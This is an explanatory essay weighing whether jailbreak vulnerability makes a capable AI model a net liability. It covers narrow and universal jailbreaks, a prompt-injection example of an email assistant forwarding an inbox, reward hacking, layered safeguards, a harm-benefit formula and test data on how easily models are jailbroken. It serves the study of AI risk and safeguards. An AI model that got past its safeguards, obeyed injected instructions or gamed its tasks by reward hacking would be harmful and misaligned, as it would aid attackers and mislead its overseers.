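# Does jailbreak vulnerability make a capable AI model a net liability to deploy?

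## Jailbreaks, safeguards and forms of release

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help its developer meant it to refuse. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to refuse requests for help with, say, a nerve agent or an attack on a hospital's network, but this training sometimes fails. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that no AI model has ever avoided being jailbroken. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

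Releasing a model to the public may do more harm than good if the model could do serious damage when misused and its safeguards are easy to get around. Governments and companies already have to act on this question. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, for all users after a report of a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

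### Why a model can know something and refuse to share it

A language model gets most of its knowledge from an early stage of training, in which it learns to predict enormous quantities of text. Developers choose the text in bulk, and the model gains abilities that nobody individually requested. For example, training on virology papers makes a model useful to virologists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says the same training may make the model better at assisting with harmful biology.

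Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has already learned subjects such as virology. They show it examples of good behaviour, including refusals, and reward the answers that human raters prefer. This changes how the model is likely to respond to such requests but does not remove its knowledge of virology.

Anthropic's June 2026 releases are the clearest evidence for this. Fable 5, for the general public, and Mythos 5, for a small group of trusted organisations, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*, a company spokesperson described the difference as "not what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow". The spokesperson added that Fable 5 without safeguards would be exceptionally strong at finding and exploiting software flaws.

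A model trained to refuse harmful requests may still comply with them. Kumari's *Explained* describes a conflict between training a model to follow instructions and training it to refuse some of them. An attacker tries to present a forbidden request in a form that the model treats as acceptable. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, explains that traditional refusal training sorts each prompt into safe or unsafe according to the intent it seems to show. This works against an openly malicious request but is unreliable when the user conceals the purpose.

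*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that models learn refusal as a special case, triggered by a coarse signal of harm and with little connection to the rest of the request. To test this, the researchers trained models on three kinds of answer: one stock refusal, one stock sentence unrelated to safety, and safety answers written for each prompt. Learning the stock refusal resembled learning a fixed sentence that ignores the prompt. Commercial developers probably use more varied refusals, so the experiment is better evidence of how shallow refusals can be than of how shallow they are in any given product.

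Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering hazardous material from its training text. This helps, particularly when the filter covers a whole field. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the datasets are huge, filters make mistakes, and whether a document is harmful depends on context. "Unlearning" methods train a finished model to lose a specific ability, but so far they have not been robust, and they remove some good uses of the ability along with the bad. Nearly all leading models also receive adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it to refuse the attacks that worked, but attackers then look for new ones.

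### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A harmless example shows the difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks. To study jailbreaks safely, researchers for *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) trained models to refuse questions on innocent subjects such as mathematics. Such a model can still do mathematics, and a prompt that gets it to solve a problem despite its training is a jailbreak. The jailbreak is narrow if it works for percentages and little else, and universal if a user can apply the same trick to almost any mathematical question and get an answer.

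Whether a jailbreak is universal or narrow matters a great deal for dangerous subjects, because serious harm often takes several steps and a narrow jailbreak may help with only one of them. Testers define "universal" differently. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls a jailbreak universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one field of misuse. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), compares such a jailbreak to a reusable key.

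The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, uses a scale from zero to three in its draft framework for rating cyber jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak scores zero for scope if it works for one specific action or target, and three if it works without redesign across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. A technique that opened up only chemistry could meet FAR.AI's threshold but would not register on the Forum's scale, which covers only cyber jailbreaks. A report that testers found "no universal jailbreak" therefore means little unless it states the threshold and the subjects tested. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* warns that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous when aimed at high-risk subjects.

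Safe behaviour under ordinary conditions is poor evidence that a model will resist jailbreaks. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from a consortium that develops standard tests for AI, therefore measures the two separately. Two systems can score alike when testers ask for harmful things directly, but differ widely in how much deliberate effort it takes to get round their safeguards.

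The dispute over deployment concerns safety-critical refusals, such as refusals to help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, whose failure could contribute to severe harm. Some other refusals hardly matter. Anthropic, for example, does not try to stop users from extracting Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and publishes these instructions itself.

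Two other kinds of failure are often called jailbreaks. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for somebody else. For example, an assistant that sorts a person's email might open a message containing a hidden order to forward the rest of the inbox. The user is typically the victim of a prompt injection, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak. Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the term, distinguishes prompt injection, which exploits an application that joins untrusted text to its developer's trusted instructions, from jailbreaking, which attacks the model's own safety filters.

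A model can also act badly when no one is attacking it. One common form is reward hacking, in which an AI exploits loopholes to score well without really completing its task (iAfrica, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). The testing company Gray Swan (2026) measures reward hacking, prompt injection and the potential for misuse with separate benchmarks. All three bear on whether a model is fit to release, and a model that resists every jailbreak could still engage in reward hacking.

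### The layers of safeguards

Refusal training is only one of the safeguards against misuse. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers and block those they detect as dangerous. Providers also monitor use for patterns of misuse, often after the event, so that they can close an account or fix a weakness. Finally, they can limit who has access to the model or to its less restricted version.

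Developers combine these measures because they expect each to fail sometimes, a strategy they call defence in depth. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring gives stronger protection than any one stage. The layers also fail in different ways, so a classifier can block a prompt that gets past the refusal training. If a prompt gets past both, the jailbreak has succeeded, but it may still leave a record that leads to the attacker losing the account the next day.

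### Dual use

Many dangerous requests are hard to block because they look the same as useful ones. The same ability serves both purposes, which is what "dual use" means. The standard example is searching code for vulnerabilities, flaws that would let an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended. A company's security staff want to find these flaws to fix them, while an attacker wants to exploit them. The request and the correct answer are often identical in both cases. The difference is who is asking and with whose permission, which a model usually cannot verify from the prompt.

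Anthropic sorts computer security requests to Fable 5 into four bands. It intends to block work with little defensive value, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual-use work, such as developing working exploits. It allows much low-risk dual-use work and intends to allow plainly benign work, such as debugging. It wants to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find, and to permit searches for those they could. The test is therefore uplift, meaning how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success above the best alternative.

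Because the classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic also sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. This causes over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests. With a wide margin, a bypass can also succeed but yield only harmless content, because the request was blocked only as a precaution. Anthropic calls these cases minor jailbreaks and puts every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to the end of June 2026 in this category. The category makes sense, but Anthropic is assessing its own model.

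OpenAI's safe-completion method trains a model to give as much help as the safety policy permits, rather than accept or refuse the whole request. For example, the model might give a general explanation without the operational detail.

### Forms of release

How much a developer can do about a jailbreak depends on how it has released the model. It can withhold the model entirely; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Google's Flamingo as an example. It can also grant vetted access, which limits the model to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Mythos 5, for example, went to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

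A hosted model open to everyone, such as Fable 5, takes requests through an app or from users' own software, but it runs on its provider's servers, so the provider sees the traffic and can change the safeguards at any time. After the June report, Anthropic trained a new classifier and, by its own figures, was blocking the technique in over 99% of cases within about two weeks.

Anyone can download the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, and run or modify the model privately. They can leave out the developer's classifiers and monitoring, and can undo the refusal training with further training. The developer cannot recall the copies. A jailbreak prompt is therefore only one way past such a model's safeguards, and perhaps not the most useful one.

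### The claim in its strong and moderate forms

A deployment is a net liability when its expected harm and costs exceed its benefits, compared with not deploying. This is different from legal liability, which concerns who is legally responsible for damage and must pay for it. An open-weight model might do more harm than good without anyone being clearly responsible in law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it unclear who should be accountable when people modify such models for harmful ends. Conversely, a company could owe damages for one misuse of a service that benefits millions.

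The strong form of the claim holds that developers and governments should treat an easily bypassed model as if it had no safeguards. On this view, the capability is intact behind the refusal and anyone determined enough can reach it with little effort, so the safeguards mostly stop people who were never much of a threat. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) supports the premise about capability, finding that the more capable Claude models lost less of their ability when jailbroken. Albergotti applied the reasoning to two Anthropic models, arguing that if Mythos is really so great a risk, then Fable 5 potentially is too. But he also allowed that Anthropic might be wrong about the dangers of Mythos. In that case, the same reasoning would make both models tolerable. The strong form therefore implies the same verdict for the guarded model as for the unguarded one, but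 someone still has to judge whether the unguarded model is too dangerous to deploy.

Much depends on how easily a model can be jailbroken. Anthropic maintains that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some non-universal jailbreak. If any bypass were enough to disqualify a model, hardly any capable model would pass. Brown (2026), in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, quotes the company's warning that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but a test that every model fails cannot distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

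In the moderate form of the argument, easily bypassed safeguards are one drawback to weigh with the others. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* takes a position close to this. It treats susceptibility to jailbreaks as a sign that a system "may be unreliable for deployment", which leaves room for other evidence. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* emphasizes how severe a breach is and how fast the countermeasures work. Anthropic's strategy rests on similar reasoning. According to the statement reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), the company aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to detect and shut down the attacks that get through.

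The strong form, unlike the moderate one, assumes that a jailbroken model is roughly equivalent to a model without safeguards. Under the Frontier Model Forum's draft, raters have to establish this for each jailbreak. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it gives an attacker roughly what a model without safeguards would, and a lower score if it gives less. The moderate form doesn't automatically justify release, however. If the capability is dangerous enough and the jailbreak is universal and takes little effort, that risk alone could outweigh all the benefits of release.

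## The argument as a calculation of harm and benefit

The argument against deploying an easily jailbroken model has several premises, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others:

1. Some people will try to use the model to cause severe harm.
2. They can get past its safeguards with little effort.
3. Nobody will stop most of them in time.
4. The model makes them more likely to succeed than the best alternative would.
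5. A successful attack causes a very large loss.
6. The resulting harm, added to the cost of the safeguards, exceeds the benefit of deploying the model.

Jailbreak tests mainly bear on the second premise. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that testers who attack a model on its developer's behalf (red teams) can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

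### The formula

A simple formula shows how the premises combine. For each form of release:

net value = B − K − H

B is the benefit of the release over a year, K is the cost of the safeguards and H is the expected harm. The harm is itself a product:

H = N × p × (1 − d) × u × L

N is the number of people who try to misuse the model, p is the chance that one of them gets past the safeguards, and d is the chance that the provider or the police then stop that person in time. N × p × (1 − d) is the number of people who use the model's help without being stopped. The uplift, u, is how much that help adds to each person's chance of success, and L is the loss from one successful attack.

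Uplift (u) here is the difference between two probabilities, not their ratio. If a model raises an attacker's chance of success from one in a million to three in a million, the chance triples, but u is only 0.000002.

The strong form of the claim, that an easily bypassed model is as bad as an unguarded one, amounts to setting p to 1 and d to 0. Both values depend on how the model is released. Open-weight release, for instance, pushes p towards 1 and d towards 0.

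The closest published formula comes from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They estimate the yearly harm with the model deployed, then subtract the harm that would have happened without it. In both cases the harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after an attacker has spent time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going.

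In this model, safeguards work by delaying attackers. Suppose an attack takes 30 days of work with an unguarded model, and getting around the safeguards takes another 90. An attacker who persists until day 120 has the same chance of success as they would have had on day 30 with the unguarded model, but many attackers will have given up by then. The simpler formula represents this process with a single number, p, which depends on the attackers' patience as well as on the safeguards.

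In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. They left out safeguards because leading models were still prone to jailbreaking, which has the same effect as assuming that every attacker gets unrestricted access. They suggest adding a factor for the chance of getting that access, and expect it to matter more as safeguards improve.

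### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model, that a successful attack costs $10 billion, and that the model's benefits are worth $500 million a year. Suppose also that the model's help adds 0.0001, or one in 10,000, to an attacker's chance of success.

With weak safeguards, 90% of these people get past the safeguards (p = 0.9), the provider stops one in ten of those (d = 0.1), and the safeguards cost nothing. With strong safeguards, 2% get through (p = 0.02), the provider stops half of those (d = 0.5), and the safeguards cost $50 million. The table gives the results in millions of dollars, first with the full uplift and then with a tenth of it.

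| Safeguards | Uplift (u) | Benefit (B) | Cost (K) | Expected harm (H) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.0001 | 500 | 0 | 810 | −310 |
| Strong | 0.0001 | 500 | 50 | 10 | +440 |
| Weak | 0.00001 | 500 | 0 | 81 | +419 |
| Strong | 0.00001 | 500 | 50 | 1 | +449 |

At the higher uplift, the weakly guarded model is a net liability. At the lower uplift it is worth deploying, although it is exactly as easy to jailbreak as before. The break-even point is where H equals B:

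1,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 × u × $10 billion = $500 million

This gives u ≈ 0.00006, or about one extra successful attack for every 16,000 people who use the model's help without interruption. Above that level of uplift, the weakly guarded model does more harm than good.

An easy jailbreak therefore matters in proportion to the uplift, u. If the jailbroken model gives attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, u is zero and so is the expected harm. If u is large, even a small chance of a jailbreak can be intolerable. With strong safeguards the break-even uplift is 0.0045, about 73 times higher than with weak ones. Strong safeguards therefore make it possible to release a much more dangerous model, but above that uplift the expected harm still exceeds the benefit.

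The example also shows where the strong form of the claim goes wrong. Both models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, but treating them as unguarded is a tolerable approximation only for the weakly guarded one. At the higher uplift, the expected harm would be $1 billion without any safeguards, compared with $810 million for the weakly guarded model and $10 million for the strongly guarded one. The approximation therefore overstates the strongly guarded model's expected harm by a factor of 100.

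### Comparing forms of release

A developer should not release a model with weak safeguards merely because its net value is positive. At the lower uplift, the weakly guarded model has a net value of $419 million, so releasing it is better than withholding it. But strong safeguards would raise this to $449 million, so releasing it without them would be a mistake.

A negative value doesn't mean that the developer should withhold the model, either. When the weakly guarded model loses $310 million, the sensible response is to spend $50 million on safeguards. These safeguards cost more than the harm they prevent only if uplift falls below about 0.000006.

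Vetted access is another option. Suppose it produces only $150 million of benefit, the checks cost $20 million, and five would-be attackers pass them. The vetted version has no safeguards against misuse, but monitoring stops four of the five in time. At an uplift of 0.0001, vetted access is worth $129 million, far less than public release with strong safeguards. At an uplift of 0.004, it is worth $90 million, while public release with strong safeguards is worth only $50 million. As models become more dangerous, vetted access can therefore become the best choice while public release is still a net benefit.

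Developers can also divide the model's uses into categories, as Anthropic does with security requests to Fable 5. Blocking the tasks that help attackers far more than defenders should reduce H a lot and B only a little.

### Problems with the formula

Nobody knows u or L with much precision. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would affect ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts. For this scenario, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times higher than the models'. For the study's other eight scenarios, the estimates of AI's effect came only from language models. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact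 figures to make decisions.

Better data would not remove the uncertainty. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) notes that even mature risk assessments, such as those for floods or industrial accidents, are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more. In the worked example, if u were off by a factor of three in either direction, the weakly guarded model could produce anything from a gain of $230 million to a loss of $1.9 billion. The strongly guarded model would still be worth $350 million if its uplift were ten times higher than expected. The formula is useless for deciding whether to deploy the weakly guarded model, but it makes a fairly convincing case for deploying the strongly guarded one.

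Rare disasters can also account for most of the expected harm. Suppose that 99 successful attacks in 100 cost $100 million each and the remaining one costs $1 trillion. The average is about $10 billion, as in the example, but 99% of it comes from the one disaster. Someone who had seen only the ordinary attacks would set L a hundred times too low and estimate the weakly guarded model's expected harm at about $8 million rather than $810 million. Murray and colleagues think the damage from cyberattacks probably follows a pattern like this, and recommend modelling the extremes separately.

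Attackers also adapt. The National Research Council reviewed a very similar formula, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. It works well for floods, and engineers have used versions of it since the nineteenth century, but terrorists, unlike rivers, look for weak targets. The Council concluded that the formula was a reasonable way to break risk into parts but inadequate for calculating the risk of terrorism. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, had already warned that methods based on it could misdirect spending on security.

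Jailbreaks have the same problem. When someone publishes a universal jailbreak, p rises for everyone at once, and N may rise as well because more people think an attack is worth trying. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden collapse of a model's safeguards. With their illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to cross the limit they had set, which would give a developer time to respond. But the simulation leaves out the feedback that worried the National Research Council, because it assumes that the new jailbreak does not change the number of attempts.

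Uplift also depends on the strength of the safeguards, because the few people who get past strong ones are probably more skilled than the rest. They may make better use of the model's help, or they may need it less. If their uplift is ten times the average, the expected harm from the strongly guarded model rises from $10 million to $100 million.

Safeguards can also reduce u when an attack takes many steps and a jailbreak works for only some of them. If each of ten steps has an independent 50% chance of yielding a usable answer, the chance of getting all ten is about one in a thousand. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, used a similar simple model to suggest that its classifiers could cut uplift by several orders of magnitude for long tasks. Real steps are not independent or equally hard, and an attacker can try again, so the true reduction is probably smaller. The prototype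 refused too many requests to be practical, so lowering p also reduced B.

### Marginal risk

Uplift depends on what attackers could use instead of the model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) used this comparison to build a framework for assessing open-weight models. They define marginal risk as the additional risk of misuse compared with closed models or older technology, such as web search. Most of the framework applies equally to hosted models.

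The framework has six steps. An assessor first specifies the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources. The second and third steps are to work out how much of this harm already happens and what defences exist, such as filters that catch fraudulent emails. The assessor then looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, given those defences, and asks how easily defenders could respond to any added risk, perhaps using the same models. Finally, the assessor states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

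Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. These studies were not necessarily wrong, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased the risk to society.

The same researchers also analysed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers already had tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images made of people without their consent to be considerable, because users could adapt open models to depict a particular person and run them on an ordinary laptop, and good defences were hard to find.

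The first of these judgements dates from February 2024, more than two years before the release of Fable 5. A low marginal risk can rise quickly as models improve, but it can also fall as alternatives spread. SecurityBrief UK reports an example of the latter from Anthropic's draft framework for rating cyber jailbreaks. Help in finding a particular flaw would have greatly benefited attackers before the flaw was publicly disclosed, but it gives them no advantage now that scanners and existing models can find it.

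Other researchers took up the framework. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, set out its six steps a few months later. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows similar logic, first estimating the risk without language models and then the risk they add. It notes that this works differently for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because there is no earlier level of risk to compare with. But most evaluations of open-weight models still do not compare them systematically with existing tools and proprietary models, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

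Anthropic used marginal reasoning to defend Fable 5 in June 2026. It said that the capability shown in the reported jailbreak was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that defenders used it every day. In the formula, this means u was close to zero for that jailbreak. Even if Anthropic was right, that would be little evidence of how much a broader jailbreak would help an attacker.

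Kapoor and colleagues point out that their framework cannot settle whether to release a model. It has no method for weighing the risk against the benefits, or for counting what society loses if the developer withholds the model. It also covers only known kinds of risk.

A more basic objection to using existing models as the baseline is that total risk could grow exponentially, even if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this argument and raises particular concern about open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw.

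Suppose, in the worked example, that ten weakly guarded models come out in succession and each raises the total uplift by 0.00001. Each adds only $81 million of expected harm and looks acceptable on its own, but by the tenth the total uplift is 0.0001 and the expected harm is $810 million. Whether this is bad depends on how much the benefits have grown. The comparison is unfair if the developer measures harm against the previous model but benefit against having no model.

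If two rival models are equally capable and equally easy to jailbreak, withdrawing one achieves little, because attackers can switch to the other. Each developer can then truthfully claim that its model adds almost no risk, even though the two together add a great deal. This is a realistic concern, since *AI Security Leaderboard* found that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold and warned that attackers could choose among them. A company deciding on its own is right to consider only what its own model adds, but a government that can set rules for every developer should also consider the combined effect of all the models.

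A comparison of harms and benefits made at release may also become outdated. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites DeepSeek's R1, whose better reasoning makes misuse more practical if the model remains open to jailbreaks. It recommends setting conditions that trigger a new evaluation and reserving the most intensive checks for open-weight models that outperform the best closed ones.

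### The precautionary reply

Some people would reject this calculation when the possible loss is catastrophic. The weakly guarded model with low uplift has an average net value of $419 million. Society gains $500 million in most years, but each year has about a 1 in 120 chance of a $10 billion attack. If the loss were a pandemic instead, later gains might never make up for it, and society could not keep taking the risk until the good years offset the bad one. The estimates are also least reliable for the rarest events, which matter most.

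A precautionary rule would instead cap the chance of catastrophe, whatever the benefits. A cap of 1 in 500 a year would rule out the weakly guarded model even at the lower uplift. It would allow the strongly guarded one, whose risk is 1 in 10,000 at the lower uplift and 1 in 1,000 at the higher. Clymer and colleagues use a related rule in their safety case, which requires the developer to keep the expected harm below a fixed threshold regardless of the benefit.

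This reply is persuasive for irreversible losses, but it doesn't avoid the main uncertainty, because an assessor still needs N, p, d and u, though not L, to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Supporters of precaution can answer that the developer should have to prove the risk is low before releasing the model. That may be reasonable for help with biological weapons, but applying it to every imaginable disaster would block almost any capable model. Withholding a model is also dangerous if defenders needed it to find flaws in a hospital's software before attackers did.

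Precaution is easiest to justify when it costs little. At the lower uplift, strong safeguards cost $50 million and cut the risk of a $10 billion attack from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 10,000. Precaution is much harder to justify if the only way to reduce the risk is to give up the whole $500 million benefit.

### Private and social costs

The formula counts costs and benefits to society as a whole, but the developer usually decides whether to deploy the model. Murray and colleagues, for example, estimate the economic damage from cyberattacks, most of which falls on the victims rather than on the company whose model helped the attacker. The developer pays the full cost of its safeguards but receives only part of the model's benefit, because many users value the model at more than they pay for it.

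Suppose the developer in the worked example earns $100 million a year before paying for safeguards, and bears 1% of the harm through damages and lost business. At the higher uplift, it keeps about $92 million with weak safeguards and about $50 million with strong ones. Weak safeguards therefore make the developer $42 million better off and society $750 million worse off. The developer would prefer strong safeguards only if it bore more than 6.25% of the harm, and legal liability is one way to increase its share.

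Reputation and the threat of government action can also make strong safeguards profitable, but they might make a developer too cautious. If one embarrassing incident could cost it $200 million in lost business, it might withhold a model that would earn it $100 million, even if the incident would do little real damage and users would lose benefits worth far more.

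## What it costs to bypass a model's safeguards

The argument against deployment assumes that attackers can easily get past a model's safeguards. Testers measure how hard this is in four main ways: the share of harmful requests that a jailbreak unlocks, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the hours an expert needs, and the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. A model can look strong on one measure and weak on another, so it matters which measure a headline is based on.

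### Attack success rate

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

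TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the developers' services. It could only have done this with models whose weights anyone can download, which excludes OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI was therefore probably comparing DeepSeek models without provider safeguards to some American models that had them. That comparison is right for an attacker who downloads DeepSeek's model, but it is weak evidence about DeepSeek's own hosted service.

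In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its official API, the interface that lets other software use the model (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The model refused every direct harmful request, but jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested, including biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The three jailbreaks tested took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of an attacker's time. The first was the quickest because someone had already posted it on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on the new one unchanged. All three had overall success rates of at least 99.6%, so the success rate alone doesn't show the tenfold difference in effort.

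The rate also depends on what the tester counts as success. A grader who accepts any cooperative reply will report a higher figure than one who looks for specific, usable instructions. Conversation length matters too. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), the success rate for Gemini 3 Pro differed by 55 percentage points between single-message and multi-message attacks. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the difference was 35 points in the opposite direction. Cisco sells AI security products, but gaps that large strongly support its point that single-message tests can't stand in for longer ones.

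### Breaks per attempt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the chance that a model's safeguards break in one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 2.9% for Astra and 6.2% for Neon. Gray Swan collects attacks through public contests, so a beginner's attempts would probably succeed less often.

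A chance of 1.4% sounds small, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt has the same chance of success, q, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one break in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For GPT-6.2 Astra and chemical weapons, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.986⁵⁰, or about 49%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 51%. The table shows the same calculation for other results, including those for the hardest and easiest models to break in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest. The contest and the benchmarks used different attacks, so their results can't be ranked against each other.

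| Model and test | Chance per attempt | Chance within 50 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, November contest | 0.3% | 14% | 231 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 51% | 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 77% | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 95% | 12 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, November contest | 11.4% | 99.8% | 6 |

Real attempts are not independent. If a classifier reliably detects a particular attack, sending it 50 times is no better than sending it once. Attackers also differ in skill. If one attacker in ten has a 14% chance per attempt and the other nine have none, the average is still 1.4%, but only about 10% of attackers succeed within 50 attempts, compared with 51% if every attacker had an independent 1.4% chance on each attempt.

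An attacker who studies each refusal and adjusts the next prompt may do much better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. iAfrica reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests. On a hosted model, though, 50 suspicious requests might get the attacker's account closed.

The contest results suggest that skill matters a great deal. Gray Swan reports 4,508 participants, 5.7 million messages and 157,308 breaks (2.8% of messages), apparently for the November contest. Only 1,179 participants, about 26%, achieved any break. If every message had the same 2.8% chance of success, a person who sent about ten messages would have a 74% chance of failing every time, but the average participant sent more than 1,200. A few very persistent people could account for many of those messages, but it is unlikely that everyone had the same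 chance.

The rate of breaks per attempt also doesn't measure how useful each break is. A break may yield a single harmful answer, and the next question may need a new break. At 1.4% per attempt, an attacker who needed ten separate breaks would make about 700 attempts on average. A universal jailbreak avoids most of this work, which is why other testers measure how hard it is to find one.

### Expert hours

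The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has its experts attack models and records how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes tests of two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got the older model to answer requests about biological misuse. The newer model required a new attack, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

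This is a large improvement, but the newer model could still be jailbroken. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and these jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. It expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop such an attack.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to jailbreak. The time also varies by request within a single model. In one example from the institute's work, a model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A company that advertises strong safeguards and a user who posts an easy jailbreak may therefore both be right, because they are talking about different requests.

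Davies himself calls time a rough metric. It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, so an expert who has broken five similar models will be faster on the sixth. Each comparison also involves very few models, which the institute does not name. The hours cover only the work of discovering a jailbreak. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work would cost $1,400, but once the jailbreak is published, everyone else can use it almost for free. The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating system, as Tom's Hardware describes it, scores ease of discovery and ease of deployment separately.

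### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* is the most detailed public attempt to put a price on a universal jailbreak. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI assembled 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. Some techniques carry the harmful request, while others change its setting or form, or follow up on the model's first answer. FAR.AI randomly chose 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations, and an experienced attacker put together another 500.

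The researchers tested these 1,500 attacks on 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were expert-reviewed technical questions with few if any legitimate uses. The other half were simpler and openly harmful.

Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so FAR.AI tested in stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If the attack worked on at least half, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new ones, and if it again worked on at least half, on all 72 in that domain. An attack counted as universal for the domain if it passed the 75% cut-off, which was 54 of the 72 requests.

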